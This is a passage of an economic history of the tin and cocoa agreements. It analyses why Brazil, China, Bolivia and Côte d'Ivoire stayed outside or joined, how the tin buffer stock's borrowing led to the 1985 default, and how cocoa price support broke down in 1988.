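A country that is only starting to export has even less reason to join, because its past exports entitle it to almost no quota. Brazil already produced tin when its output rose sharply in the 1980s, but a quota based on its earlier exports would have held back most of that growth.

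## Tin: Brazil, China and Bolivia outside the Tin Council

Brazil's share of the world's tin mining rose from 3.5 percent in 1981, the year before the sixth tin agreement began, to 13 percent in 1985. By then the Tin Council had run out of money defending the price. Brazil and China never belonged to the council, and Bolivia left when the fifth agreement ended in 1982. The three had little else in common. Brazil's tin was the cheapest in the world to produce, and its output was growing fast. China sold little abroad until 1985. Bolivia's tin was among the most expensive to produce, and its output was falling.

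### How the members lost half the market

The table uses mine output and trade figures from ECLAC and UNCTAD (1989), a joint study by the UN's economic commission for Latin America and its trade and development body. Brazil's output for 1988 comes from Mallory, and the figures for 1989 and 1990 come from UNCTAD's *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995). The members' shares count Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and, until July 1982, Bolivia. They also count all of Africa, although Nigeria and Zaire were the only African members, so they are a few percentage points too high.

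| Year | Brazil: mined | Brazil: metal exports | China: mined | China: exports of metal and ore | Council members' share of world output | Share without communist countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 5.4 | 74% | 88% |
| 1979 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 74% | 88% |
| 1980 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 75% | 87% |
| 1981 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 74% | 87% |
| 1982 | 8.2 | 4.2 | about 16 | 4.3 | 71%, then 59% without Bolivia | 83%, then 69% |
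| 1983 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 49% | 60% |
| 1984 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 49% | 61% |
| 1985 | 26.5 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 44% | 56% |
| 1986 | 25.4 | 19.2 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 45% | 60% |
| 1987 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 | 23.2 | 45% | 61% |
| 1988 | 44.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1989 | about 55 | – | about 46 | 31.7 | – | – |
| 1990 | 40.4 | – | 44.0 | – | – | – |

*Output and exports in thousands of tonnes of tin. China's output for 1982 is an estimate from the world total.*

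Producers in the first tin agreement accounted for about 90 percent of tin output outside the communist countries. Members still accounted for 87 percent on that basis in 1981, or 74 percent if the total includes China and the Soviet Union. Mallory reports that the members' share fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984, a slightly smaller fall than the one in the table.

Bolivia's departure accounted for 12 points of the fall. Most of the rest came between 1982 and 1985, when the members cut output under export controls and Brazil's output tripled.

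### Why Brazil stayed out

Most of Brazil's tin lies in loose river deposits near the surface, which are far cheaper to mine than underground rock. ECLAC and UNCTAD found that only Indonesia had comparable costs, and most of Indonesia's output came from expensive gravel-pump mines and fairly cheap offshore dredging. Smelting cost Brazil twice as much as it cost Malaysia or Thailand because the ore had to travel so far, but mining accounts for most of the cost of tin.

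Brazil was a minor exporter when the members negotiated the sixth agreement. In 1978 it used 5,200 tonnes of tin and mined 6,300. In 1979 it also imported ore containing about 4,200 tonnes of tin for its smelters. Then miners began to work Pitinga, a large, rich deposit in the Amazon. By 1982 Brazil had stopped importing ore, and from 1983 it exported most of the new output.

Joining would have meant accepting export controls just as this growth began. If Brazil had cut its 1981 exports by the same proportion as the members, it would have sold about 3,000 tonnes in 1984. It sold nearly five times as much, at a price the council was supporting. According to Mallory, Brazil did not want an international body to hold back a young industry. In May 1985, Malaysia's minister for primary industries warned that the market might collapse unless Brazil curbed its exports, and other producers urged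 Brazil to join. Brazil refused then and again in November, after the default.

Brazil's largest tin company, Paranapanema, also stood to lose from a price collapse. Its shares fell by half in the two weeks after the Tin Council stopped buying. In March 1986 it offered to put cash into a rescue and freeze its output, which the council's members would have welcomed a year earlier. By then Paranapanema was producing more tin than all of Bolivia, so its sales affected the price. Even so, Brazil could expect to survive a price war better than any other country. When tin fell below £4,000 a tonne in March 1986, it was below the average cost of production in every country except Brazil.

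### What China sold

The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe imported between about 23,000 and 28,000 tonnes of tin metal every year from 1978 to 1985. China exported tin throughout this period, selling between 2,000 and 5,600 tonnes a year until 1984, or between 12 and 35 percent of what it mined. Both sets of figures are inconsistent with Rogers's statement that communist countries broadly produced what they consumed and traded only small amounts.

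As a group, the communist countries were net buyers of tin from the rest of the world, which helped the council support the price. Their net purchases of metal and ore fell from about 22,000 tonnes in 1984 to about 8,000 in 1985, almost entirely because China's exports rose from 3,000 tonnes to more than 16,000.

In 1985 China's tin exports grew by 13,000 tonnes and Brazil's by 5,500, though accounts of the default mostly discuss Brazil. The annual figures do not show how much of the Chinese tin reached the market before the council stopped buying in October. If most of it did, the growth in China's exports that year added more to the council's final difficulties than the growth in Brazil's. From 1982 to 1985, however, Brazil mattered far more. Its exports exceeded their 1981 level by a total of 28,000 tonnes, and China's by about 5,000.

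China sold mostly refined metal at first. By 1987 it was shipping 17,600 tonnes of tin as metal, nearly half of it to the United States, and 5,600 tonnes in ore, which went to smelters elsewhere in Asia. In 1989 it exported more tin in ore (21,800 tonnes) than as metal (9,900 tonnes), but by 1993 it was selling almost all of it as metal.

### Why Bolivia left an agreement that raised the price

Bolivia withdrew even though it needed a high tin price more than any other large producer. Nearly all its tin lies underground, its costs were among the highest in the world, and tin brought in about a quarter of its export earnings. But Bolivia also wanted the council to guarantee high-cost countries generous quotas, and many consuming countries rejected the idea of using the agreement to raise producers' incomes. Mallory says only that Bolivia decided the sixth agreement did not meet its interests.

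Bolivia's finances suggest why it stayed out. The state mining company, COMIBOL, had accumulated a deficit of more than $153 million by 1979. In 1980 the government opened a second smelter, and from then on the national smelting company used less than two-thirds of its capacity. Export controls would have left more of that capacity idle. Membership also required a contribution to the buffer stock. If Bolivia's share had matched its 15.61 percent of listed production, it would have owed about 2,300 tonnes of tin or the equivalent in cash, roughly £16 million at the floor price of July 1982. Outside the agreement, Bolivia avoided the export controls and the contribution, and still sold at the price the members defended.

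Staying outside the council did not bring Bolivia much extra business. Its output fell from 29,800 tonnes in 1981 to 16,100 in 1985, even though it had no quota. Without Bolivia, the council had less money and covered less of the world's tin, but Bolivia did not add tin to the market as Brazil did.

Bolivia did not object to supply control itself. In 1983 it joined Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Australia, Nigeria and Zaire in the Association of Tin Producing Countries, which had no consumer members. Malaysia had considered leaving the council for a producers' cartel, but others persuaded it to stay.

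### The squeeze of 1982 to 1985

Tin was already in surplus when the sixth agreement began. Between 1978 and 1983 the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin than it used. In 1981, during the worst recession for fifty years, consumption fell to 85 percent of production. The council nevertheless raised its price range late that year, and in April 1982 it imposed strict export controls to defend the new floor.

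The members cut their exports by almost 40 percent and kept them down for three years. Their mine output fell by nearly a third.

| Mine output, thousand tonnes | 1981 | 1984 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 59.9 | 41.3 | −18.6 |
| Indonesia | 35.3 | 23.2 | −12.1 |
| Thailand | 31.5 | 21.6 | −9.9 |
| Australia | 12.3 | 7.9 | −4.4 |
| Africa | 8.5 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| **Members together** | **147.5** | **102.0** | **−45.5** |
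| Bolivia | 29.8 | 19.9 | −9.9 |
| Brazil | 8.3 | 20.0 | +11.7 |
| China | 16.0 | 17.5 | +1.5 |
| Other Asian countries | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Rest of the world | 29.3 | 33.6 | +4.3 |
| **World** | **238.9** | **206.9** | **−32.0** |

Brazil's growth in output offset about a quarter of the members' cut. Bolivia's output fell by almost as much as Brazil's rose, so the two together mined only 1,800 tonnes more in 1984 than in 1981. For the council, this was luck, because it controlled neither country's mines.

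Smuggling did damage comparable to that of Brazil's exports. According to Mallory, Brazil raised its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, and smugglers in Southeast Asia moved a similar amount out of the member countries. The council knew about the smuggling and did not stop it. Smuggling let miners with quotas sell tin at close to the supported price without it counting against anyone's limit.

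Official statistics probably recorded some of this tin as the output of countries that hadn't mined it. Output in "other" Asian countries rose from 8,000 tonnes in 1981 to 18,800 in 1983, then fell to 1,300 by 1987, after the export controls had ended. Part of that drop may have come from small mines closing when the price fell, but Singapore's trade figures also suggest that the origin of some tin was misrecorded. Singapore, which bought ore to resell it, recorded imports of 2,700 tonnes of tin in ore in 1983 and exports of 7,900.

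The high price also encouraged tin production in countries that belonged to the council only as consumers and so faced no export controls. Canada, for example, was preparing to open its first tin mine in 1985.

The buffer stock manager had to buy the tin that the controls failed to keep off the market. He bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, about a quarter of a year's world consumption, then 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984. More than four-fifths of these purchases came in the first year, when Brazil mined only 8,200 tonnes. Brazil's output grew afterwards, which made the stock harder to sell and kept the price near the floor while the council paid interest on the tin it had already bought.

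### A smaller stock, stretched by borrowing

The sixth agreement was meant to have much more money than earlier ones. Producer and consumer governments were each to finance half of a "normal" stock of 30,000 tonnes, and the council was to borrow enough for another 20,000 tonnes. With Bolivia, the United States and the Soviet bloc absent, governments financed only about 20,000 tonnes of the normal stock.

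The treaty's lists of production and consumption explain almost the whole shortfall. The governments present at the start had 79 percent of listed production and 49 percent of listed consumption. If contributions followed those percentages, producers would owe 11,850 tonnes and consumers 7,350, a total of 19,200. On that basis, absent consumers reduced the stock by more than twice as much as absent producers did, with the United States alone responsible for about 4,000 of the missing tonnes. Brazil's absence had almost no effect on the stock's size, because Brazil was still a small producer when negotiators drew up the lists.

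The council also inherited about half of the 49,385 tonnes of tin that the fifth agreement held when it ended. Together with the new agreement's normal and additional stocks, this makes a total close to 62,823 tonnes, which Rogers gives as the most the manager could control. The new agreement therefore began with plenty of tin but very little cash.

Since 1965 the council had been able to borrow against its tin. Banks lent 70 to 75 percent of the metal's value, and the manager could use the loan to buy more tin, pledge that tin for another loan, and buy again. Rogers calls this "pyramiding". For example, a manager with 10,000 tonnes worth £8,000 a tonne, or £80 million, could borrow £60 million at 75 percent and buy another 7,500 tonnes, then pledge those for £45 million and buy 5,625 more. If he carried on until he had nothing left to pledge, he would hold 40,000 tonnes and owe £240 million.

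But if the price falls 10 percent, the 40,000 tonnes are worth £288 million, and at 75 percent the banks will lend only £216 million against them. They want £24 million back, but he has no cash and no unpledged tin. Selling would push the price down further. A fall of 25 percent would wipe out everything the members had put in.

The manager's holdings were also limited, and purchases for future delivery counted towards the limit. He avoided it by using deals that traders called "special borrows", in which a broker bought tin for cash and agreed to sell it to the council later. The broker owned the tin in the meantime, so it stayed off the market without appearing in the council's stock. The council's quarterly figures left these deals out, and it is still unclear how well the members understood them.

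None of this was possible in 1958, when the first agreement's buffer stock ran out of money defending the floor price. The council owned its tin outright and had no bank debts and few other obligations, whereas by 1985 running out of cash made it insolvent.

### The default of 24 October 1985

The council set its price range in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but bought tin and borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar strengthened, the floor price rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the value of the council's tin in pounds fell, and the banks asked for more security.

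By then the members could abandon the floor, lower it, put in more money, or tighten the export controls. Canada recommended lowering the floor. Malaysia refused, and it could block the change alone because lowering the floor needed two-thirds of the votes in each group. Producers were reluctant to tighten the controls because non-members might export more. In March the council had settled on a compromise that let the manager trade below the floor without officially lowering it.

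Malaysia had this veto partly because Bolivia and Brazil were not members. If they had been, and votes had followed 1984 output, Malaysia would have had about 300 votes, too few to block a change by itself. But Bolivia, with about 150 votes, would very likely have sided with Malaysia to keep the price up, so the two countries' membership might not have changed the result.

In May the council's executive chairman warned members that without effective controls the market could collapse, leaving the council unable to repay its debts. The manager asked for more money in September and urged members to seek an agreement with producers outside the council. The producers' association agreed in principle to provide £60 million. One producing country promised an early instalment in October but never paid it. The banks then froze the council's credit. On 24 October the manager telephoned the London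 Metal Exchange, where most of the world's tin contracts were traded, to say that he had no money left. The exchange suspended tin trading until June 1989.

An auditors' report put the council's gross liabilities on that day at £897 million. The council held 52,540 tonnes of tin in its own name, controlled another 26,845 tonnes in the names of banks and brokers, and had agreed to buy 63,504 tonnes for later delivery. After allowing for contracts with prices already settled, 120,819 tonnes still had to be valued and probably sold. That was about eight months of world consumption.

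Rogers gives the debts as "over £300 million" rather than £897 million, most likely because he counted only the bank loans. Banks were owed a third of the larger figure, or £299 million, and brokers the rest. The £897 million overstates the loss, because much of it was the price of tin that the council had agreed to buy and could have resold. The creditors were claiming £513 million by 1989, after selling some of the tin and settling some of the debts. They accepted £182.5 million that December.

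The 22 members had denied throughout owing anything, and the English courts agreed with them because the council was a separate legal body. Britain and Japan closed the final gap by paying more than their share. An earlier rescue had failed in March 1986, when Indonesia and Thailand rejected it despite Paranapanema's offer. Indonesia thought its £15 million contribution was too much for what it would gain.

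The tin price fell from £8,330 a tonne on the day before the default to below £4,000 within five months. Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines in 1986, and Thailand closed 40 percent. Bolivia, which had left the agreement but still depended on its price support, suffered most. Its output halved between 1985 and 1987, and more than 20,000 miners lost their jobs.

### Producers try again without consumers

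The Association of Tin Producing Countries had done little while the council still ran the market, but in March 1987 it introduced its own export quotas, meant to cut exports by 8 percent. Its seven members mined about half the world's tin that year. Brazil attended as an observer and agreed to limit its exports, and China also cooperated without joining.

For two years the scheme seemed to work. Consumption exceeded production by about 45,000 tonnes between 1986 and 1988, and most of the stocks left over from the default disappeared. The price recovered from a low of $5,485 a tonne in June 1986 to $10,297 in April 1989. The quotas were only partly responsible, because the collapse had closed many high-cost mines before the quotas began, and a stronger world economy raised demand.

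The higher price soon led to more tin production, above all in Brazil. In 1987 prospectors discovered Bom Futuro, a huge deposit near the Bolivian border, and thousands of independent miners moved in. *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* (Christian Science Monitor, October 1990) put Brazil's illegal output in 1989 at 12,000 tonnes. Miners reportedly sold tin to Bolivian smugglers, often in exchange for gold or cocaine. Official exporters could keep to Brazil's quota while smuggled tin left the country outside it.

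But illegal mining doesn't explain all of the growth. Brazil's total output almost doubled between 1987 and 1989, to about 55,000 tonnes. Without the illegal tin, it was about 43,000 tonnes, about 50 percent more than in 1987. Brazil and China together mined about 42 percent of the world's tin in 1989. China exported 31,700 tonnes that year, up from 23,200 in 1987. Both countries had agreed to hold back, and these large increases support the conclusion in Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1994) that Brazilian and Chinese sales did much to make the association's limits ineffective.

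The association expected Brazil to join at its meeting in Cochabamba, Bolivia, in October 1990. The Brazilian government said it needed more time to control illegal mining, though it agreed to cut output by 6 percent to 39,000 tonnes in 1991. The president of Bolivia's private mining association doubted that the Brazilian government could control the miners at Bom Futuro.

Output fell much further, to 29,500 tonnes in 1991 and 21,700 in 1992. UNCTAD attributes this mainly to the government's concern about environmental damage in the Amazon. It also suggests that Paranapanema may have realised that selling so much was against its own interest. The company cut its output from 16,000 tonnes in 1992 to 13,000 in 1993 and planned only 7,000 for 1994. So the largest outsider did eventually restrain its output, but probably more because of low prices and domestic politics than because of any promise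 to other producers.

China filled much of the gap this left. It mined 51,000 tonnes in 1993, more than any other country, while the association's share of world output fell to 39 percent. The price of tin fell to a record low of $4,375 a tonne that October.

In April 1994 China joined the association and accepted an export quota of 20,000 tonnes for the year, about half of what it had exported in 1993. Measured by 1993 output, its membership raised the association's coverage to 66 percent. Brazil, with another 14 percent, had still not joined when UNCTAD reported in June 1995. At a meeting in 1993, before China joined, the existing members had favoured re-examining the quota scheme because it seemed to have so little effect on the price.

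## Cocoa: Côte d'Ivoire's refusal of the 1980 agreement

Côte d'Ivoire refused the 1980 cocoa agreement, which relied on a buffer stock paid for by a small levy on cocoa. It objected to the rule for lowering the price at which the stock would buy. The agreement set no export quotas, so Côte d'Ivoire did not share Brazil's reason for staying out of the tin agreement, which was to avoid export controls. Côte d'Ivoire accepted the next cocoa agreement in 1986, so the same large exporter was first outside an agreement and then inside one.

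### A floor that fell automatically

Article 27 of the treaty, in the United Nations text, set an official minimum price of 100 US cents a pound and a maximum of 160. But the manager had to start buying when the market price fell to 110 cents and start selling when it rose to 150, so the working floor was 110 cents, or about $2,425 a tonne. The manager used a five-day average of futures prices (prices for cocoa to be delivered in the coming months) in New York and London.

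The floor fell if defending it required buying too much cocoa. Once the manager's net purchases passed 100,000 tonnes within twelve months, the council had to meet within ten working days. The buying and selling prices then both fell by four cents unless the council voted to stop the cut. Another 75,000 tonnes within twelve months led to a second cut.

| | Manager buys at | Manager sells at |
|---|---|---|
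| At the start | 110 cents | 150 cents |
| After net purchases of more than 100,000 tonnes | 106 cents | 146 cents |
| After more than 75,000 tonnes more | 102 cents | 142 cents |

The treaty allowed no more than two such cuts in a row during its first three years, so the automatic rule could not lower the buying price below 102 cents in that time. Heavy sales from the stock would likewise raise both prices by the same steps.

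Stopping a price cut required a special vote (two-thirds of each group), so importers with slightly more than a third of their group's votes could force the cut even if every exporter opposed it. The European Community had enough votes to do this alone, even if Côte d'Ivoire had joined. Exporters could force a price increase in the same way, but cocoa prices were falling in 1981 and nobody expected the manager to be selling soon.

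### Côte d'Ivoire's objection

According to the French government's explanation to the Sénat, Côte d'Ivoire objected in principle to any automatic adjustment that could lower the minimum price, not just to the size of the cut or the level of the trigger. The United States rejected the same compromise as too generous to producers.

Côte d'Ivoire exported about 325,000 tonnes of cocoa in 1978/79. At that volume, a four-cent price cut would cost it about $29 million a year, and two cuts would cost $57 million. These sums were modest, but the cuts would come during a glut, when the country's earnings were already falling. Its production costs were also higher than Brazil's or Malaysia's, so a price that Brazil could accept might not cover an Ivorian grower's costs.

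An automatic rule also had a practical drawback, because traders knew the trigger in advance. If they expected the manager to reach 100,000 tonnes, they had a reason to sell to him at 110 cents while they could and to delay their own buying until the floor dropped. That would use up his money sooner and make the cut more likely.

The French government defended the cuts by arguing that cocoa was now permanently overproduced. Chocolate is not a necessity, and manufacturers can replace or dilute cocoa when it becomes expensive, so producers might have to accept a lower price to revive consumption. The tin agreement, under which Malaysia could block reductions in the floor price, later strengthened this argument.

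The rubber agreement adjusted its price range to follow past market prices, and rubber producers came to share Côte d'Ivoire's view. Christopher Gilbert, in the volume edited by Prakash, says they disliked the downward revisions and eventually lost interest because the agreement did too little to stabilize prices. An automatic adjustment rule can keep a buffer stock solvent and still give producers little reason to join or stay.

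### Ivorian cocoa in the 1980s

Côte d'Ivoire was planting heavily well before it refused the treaty. The area under cocoa grew from 611,000 hectares in 1973 to about 1.4 million in 1983, according to Country Studies' *Cocoa*, and output grew faster as trees planted in the late 1970s and early 1980s reached their prime. By 1988 the country was producing more than 500,000 tonnes a year.

The table compares the export shares available to negotiators in 1980 with crops later in the decade. The figures for Brazil, Nigeria and Malaysia are 1986–87 forecasts from *Economic Review* (1986), a Sri Lankan magazine, which put the world crop at about 1.9 million tonnes. The Ivorian share is for 1987 and comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky--Cocoa Skids*.

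| Country | Share of the nine larger exporters' trade, 1975/76–1978/79 | Crop, 1986–87 (tonnes) | Share of world crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 26% | – | – |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 23% | about 550,000 | 29% |
| Brazil | 20% | 440,000 | 23% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 80,000 | 4% |
| Malaysia | 2% | 150,000 | 8% |

*The two sets of shares have different bases, so small differences between them mean little. The Ivorian crop is 29 percent of 1.9 million tonnes.*

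Nigeria's crop was heading for its lowest level in nearly forty years, and Ghana's exports had already fallen sharply before 1980. Malaysia, which also stayed out of the 1980 agreement, had doubled its output in five years, but it started from so little that this added only about 75,000 tonnes. Ivorian output in the late 1980s was more than 200,000 tonnes above the country's 1978/79 exports.

Joining would not have prevented this growth. Many of the trees had been planted before the agreement took effect in August 1981. Under Article 45, each exporting member decided whether to adjust its production, and under Article 46 exporters were asked not to restrict supply artificially. The council could adopt "supplementary measures" by special vote, but only after the buffer stock was full. Unlike the tin producers, members of the cocoa agreement were not cutting their exports.

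### The purchases of 1981 and 1982

The agreement began in a weak market. A world recession, a strong dollar and high interest rates made the surplus worse, and in the 1981–82 cocoa year the world produced about 135,000 tonnes more than it used. The price stayed below 110 cents throughout, although the manager was buying.

His purchases cost about $170 million, enough to buy 70,000 tonnes at 110 cents a pound or 100,000 tonnes at 77 cents, so he probably bought an amount between the two. This was well over half the year's surplus, but less than half of the 250,000 tonnes the treaty allowed him to hold. He stopped while the price was still below the level at which the treaty required him to buy, almost certainly for lack of money. Gilbert says a shortage of finance severely handicapped the cocoa agreements.

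The levy was far too small to pay for the stock's purchases. One cent a pound is about $22 a tonne, so even a levy on an entire world crop of 1.5 million tonnes would have raised only $33 million a year. Buying the whole surplus of 1981–82 at 110 cents a pound would have cost about $327 million, or ten years of that income, and filling the stock would have cost about $606 million. The manager could spend $170 million because the two previous agreements had passed on their unspent levy money.

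Article 31 also let the council borrow commercially against the cocoa in store. Members were not individually responsible for repaying the loans, so a lender's security was the cocoa and future levies, neither of which was very attractive while the price was falling.

Under the clause that had kept Côte d'Ivoire out, the first automatic cut would come only after purchases passed 100,000 tonnes. The money ran short at about that point.

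### Who paid the levy

How far Côte d'Ivoire was free riding depends partly on how the levy was collected under Article 35. Members had to charge it once, either when a member first exported the cocoa or when a member first imported it. The French government oversimplified this when it told its parliament that the levy was collected in the producing country. Members had to treat cocoa arriving from a non-member as originating there unless someone proved that it originated in a member country. They could not import cocoa without a certificate showing that the levy had been paid.

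| Sale | Where the levy fell |
|---|---|
| Ghana to France | On export from Ghana |
| Ghana to the United States | On export from Ghana |
| Côte d'Ivoire to France | On arrival in France |
| Côte d'Ivoire to the United States | Nowhere |

French importers paid the levy on Ivorian cocoa, but Ivorian sellers probably bore the cost. Ghanaian beans reached France with the levy already paid, so Ivorian beans had to be a cent a pound cheaper before the levy to compete. Côte d'Ivoire therefore avoided the levy only on cocoa it sold to non-members, of which the United States was by far the largest.

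The full levy on Côte d'Ivoire's exports of 325,000 tonnes came to about $7.2 million a year. Members accounted for 61 percent of world imports. If Ivorian exports were spread in the same proportion, 39 percent went to non-members, and the country avoided about $2.8 million a year. It could have saved at most $7.2 million, by selling all its cocoa to non-members. It also avoided a share of the organisation's administrative costs.

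The buffer stock lost very little through this gap. At 110 cents a pound, $2.8 million would have bought less than 1,200 tonnes of cocoa, and that year's surplus was 135,000 tonnes. The tin stock had lost far more because of governments that stayed out.

By staying out, Côte d'Ivoire also gave up some benefits of membership. Under Article 36, the manager had to give sellers in exporting member countries the first chance to supply the stock. If the agreement ended and the manager sold off the cocoa, any money left after debts were paid would go back to exporting members under Article 39, in proportion to the exports on which they had paid the levy. The council would make separate rules for distributing levies collected on imports, so Côte d'Ivoire had no guaranteed claim to the money collected on its own cocoa.

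### Did producers really gain a billion dollars?

Any free ride would have come much more from a higher world price than from the levy. Kobena Erbynn, executive director of the International Cocoa Organization, which ran the agreement, told a United Nations trade conference in July 1987 that cocoa-producing countries had gained between $1.0 and $1.2 billion from 1981/82 to 1983/84. The gain came from buffer stock operations that cost about $170 million, Erbynn said (Raghavan 1987, *UNCTAD-VII*).

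That is a gain of 10 to 12 cents a pound, spread over three world crops of about 1.5 million tonnes each. Côte d'Ivoire grew at least a fifth of the cocoa, so its share would be $200 million or more over the three years, while staying out saved it perhaps $8 million on the levy. It would have received the higher price as a member too, because the manager's purchases hardly depended on whether it joined. On these figures, Côte d'Ivoire benefited from a scheme it had refused to join, but it can't have refused in order to save money.

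The estimate needs checking, since nobody can observe what the price would have been without the purchases. A rough test is to ask how responsive to price buyers would have to be for the estimate to be right. Suppose the manager bought 80,000 tonnes at an average of 96 cents a pound, which comes to $170 million, and that the market would otherwise have had to absorb this cocoa within the three years. Those 80,000 tonnes are 5.3 percent of a year's crop. The price needed to sell that much more cocoa depends on the elasticity of demand.

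| Demand elasticity | Price without the purchases | Gain to all producers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82 cents | $480 million |
| 0.15 | 71 cents | $830 million |
| 0.1 | 63 cents | $1.1 billion |

The Organization's figure is right only if the elasticity is about 0.1. An elasticity that low is possible, because cocoa makes up a small part of the price of a chocolate bar, but it is at the bottom of the range World Bank economists found for coffee.

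The estimate overstates the gain because it leaves out two effects. If the manager had not bought the surplus, private traders would have bought some of it to resell later, and they might have held some of it beyond 1984. The manager would also have to sell his own cocoa eventually, which would lower producers' earnings after 1983/84, when the estimate ends.

A proper test would use a statistical model of the cocoa market, the usual method for judging commodity agreements. Researchers would fit the model to past harvests, consumption, stocks and prices, then rerun it with the manager's purchases set to zero, letting private storage and later harvests respond. They could check the model against the 1970s, when the agreements bought no cocoa. If it could not reproduce prices in those years, there would be little reason to trust its results for 1982.

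In 1988 a rumour that Côte d'Ivoire had sold up to 100,000 tonnes from its withheld crop cut the New York price by 5 percent in a day. If a similar effect had raised prices in the early 1980s by 5 percent for three years, producers would have earned about $500 million more. The comparison is loose, because traders already knew that the Ivorian cocoa existed and may not have fully believed the rumour.

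Gilbert concludes that the cocoa agreements never had enough finance or member countries to have more than a small effect on the market. Erbynn's estimate of a 10 to 12 cent increase per pound would not be a small effect, but he was defending his organisation and urging the United States and Malaysia to join it, so he had reason to be generous. A gain of several hundred million dollars seems more likely than a billion, and would still have been a large return on $170 million.

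### Côte d'Ivoire joins

Negotiations for a new agreement took nearly two years, and at first Côte d'Ivoire refused again. In March 1986 its agriculture minister complained that anonymous speculators on the New York, Chicago, London and Paris exchanges set the price of cocoa. He said the proposed agreement could not guarantee producers a fair price that reflected their rising costs. The two sides settled the price levels and the rules for adjusting them only after other governments had persuaded Côte d'Ivoire to return. The minister then called the result a "dynamic compromise" and said the new agreement had more resources to steady prices.

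The 1986 agreement took effect on 20 January 1987 with Côte d'Ivoire among its members, according to the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1986* (1986). The buffer stock was still limited to 250,000 tonnes, with a possible extension of 100,000. Governments had signed the text nine months after the tin default, and Article 7 took away the council's general power to borrow. The Tractatenblad's *Internationale Cacao-overeenkomst, 1986* (1987) shows that the council had to state this restriction on borrowing in its contracts, so that anyone dealing with it would know about it.

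The voting formula also changed to use exports over the latest three years instead of four, which slightly helped countries with growing exports, such as Côte d'Ivoire.

By July 1987 members accounted for 90 percent of world exports, up from 72 percent in 1981, and for 60 percent of imports. Malaysia was the only important producer still outside the agreement. Erbynn expected the agreement to be able to pay for a full stock by itself.

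### Price support breaks down

The cocoa market was by then in its fourth year of surplus. Growers had planted too many trees, and chocolate sales in rich countries were no longer growing much. In January 1988 the council agreed to resume buying. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreement to Support Price of Cocoa Gives Lift to Futures* reported that the New York price rose by only $19 on the news, to $1,902 a tonne, partly because traders had expected the agreement.

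| 1988 | Event | Futures price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| January | Council agrees to resume buying | $1,902 |
| Mid-March | Stock reaches its limit during the month; Côte d'Ivoire stops selling | $1,507 |
| About two months later | Côte d'Ivoire still withholding | $1,685 |
| Next day | Rumour of a large Ivorian sale | $1,596 |
| Just before the September talks | Ivorian minister doubts that the Organization will survive | $1,220 |
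| September, after two weeks of talks | No agreement on a price to defend | $1,280 (London) |

The price fell by a fifth between January and mid-March, even as the manager bought the last of the 250,000 tonnes he was allowed to hold. That limit was about 13 percent of a year's world crop.

Côte d'Ivoire then tried to raise the price alone by withdrawing from the cash market. At first this worked more visibly than the manager's purchases had. The Los Angeles Times' *Cocoa Prices Dive on Reports of Big Sale* reported that the price rose by 12 percent in about two months, before the rumour of a sale reversed half of the gain in a day. Traders knew that the withheld cocoa would have to be sold eventually. While Côte d'Ivoire, itself accused of free riding in 1981, held its cocoa back, every other exporter could free ride by selling at the better price, including Malaysia, which belonged to no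 agreement.

Côte d'Ivoire was also slow to pay its levies. By the September talks it owed the Organization about $48 million. At the old rate of one cent a pound, that would be the levy on 2.2 million tonnes, or about four years of Ivorian production. The country had been a member for less than two years, so the new agreement must have charged considerably more. Other producers were reluctant to pay too, and one New York analyst asked how the Organization could support prices without the cash to keep going.

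The members planned to withhold another 120,000 tonnes. But they first had to agree on a target price, and after two weeks of talks in September they had not done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cocoa Prices Fall to 12-Year Low*. By then the market price was only a little over half the 110 cents that the 1980 agreement was meant to defend.

In October reports circulated that Côte d'Ivoire would not lower the price it paid its farmers. The Los Angeles Times' *Cocoa Futures Jump on Ivory Coast Reports* said that traders took this to mean the country would go on withholding cocoa, and that prices jumped. But world stocks were at a record high and the new Ivorian harvest was about to begin. Farmers who still received the old price had no reason to produce less, so the government was withholding one crop while paying for the next.

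### What membership changed

Comparing the two agreements doesn't isolate the effect of Ivorian membership, because the glut of 1988 was larger and had lasted longer than the one in 1981. An agreement without Côte d'Ivoire might have failed sooner. But the buffer stock reached its limit in 1988 even though the agreement covered 90 percent of exports, so missing exporters can't have been the main weakness. Even with Côte d'Ivoire as a member, the council had no power to limit Ivorian planting.

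In one respect, the council depended on Côte d'Ivoire more after it joined. While Côte d'Ivoire was outside the agreement, the rules required importing members to collect the levy on its cocoa at their own ports. After it joined, the Organization was waiting for $48 million from its government, which was short of money because cocoa prices had fallen. The same fall had emptied the buffer stock's account, to which Côte d'Ivoire was the largest contributor.

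The disagreement over price also continued in the council after Côte d'Ivoire joined. A country with 29 percent of world output needed few allies to defeat any proposal that required two-thirds of the exporters' votes. Concessions on price had persuaded Côte d'Ivoire to join, but they could not settle in advance what members should do if the market fell far below the agreed price. Members needed either an automatic rule, which Côte d'Ivoire had rejected in 1980, or a new agreement during a slump, which they failed to reach in September 1988.

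## The United States as the largest absent consumer

The United States bought more tin and more cocoa than any other country, but it joined only one of the six tin agreements and none of the four cocoa agreements concluded between 1972 and 1986. A producer outside an agreement sells at the supported price without helping to support it, as Brazil did with tin. A consumer outside avoids contributing to the buffer stock, but it still pays the supported price and has no say in how high that price is set.

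### What a missing buyer changes

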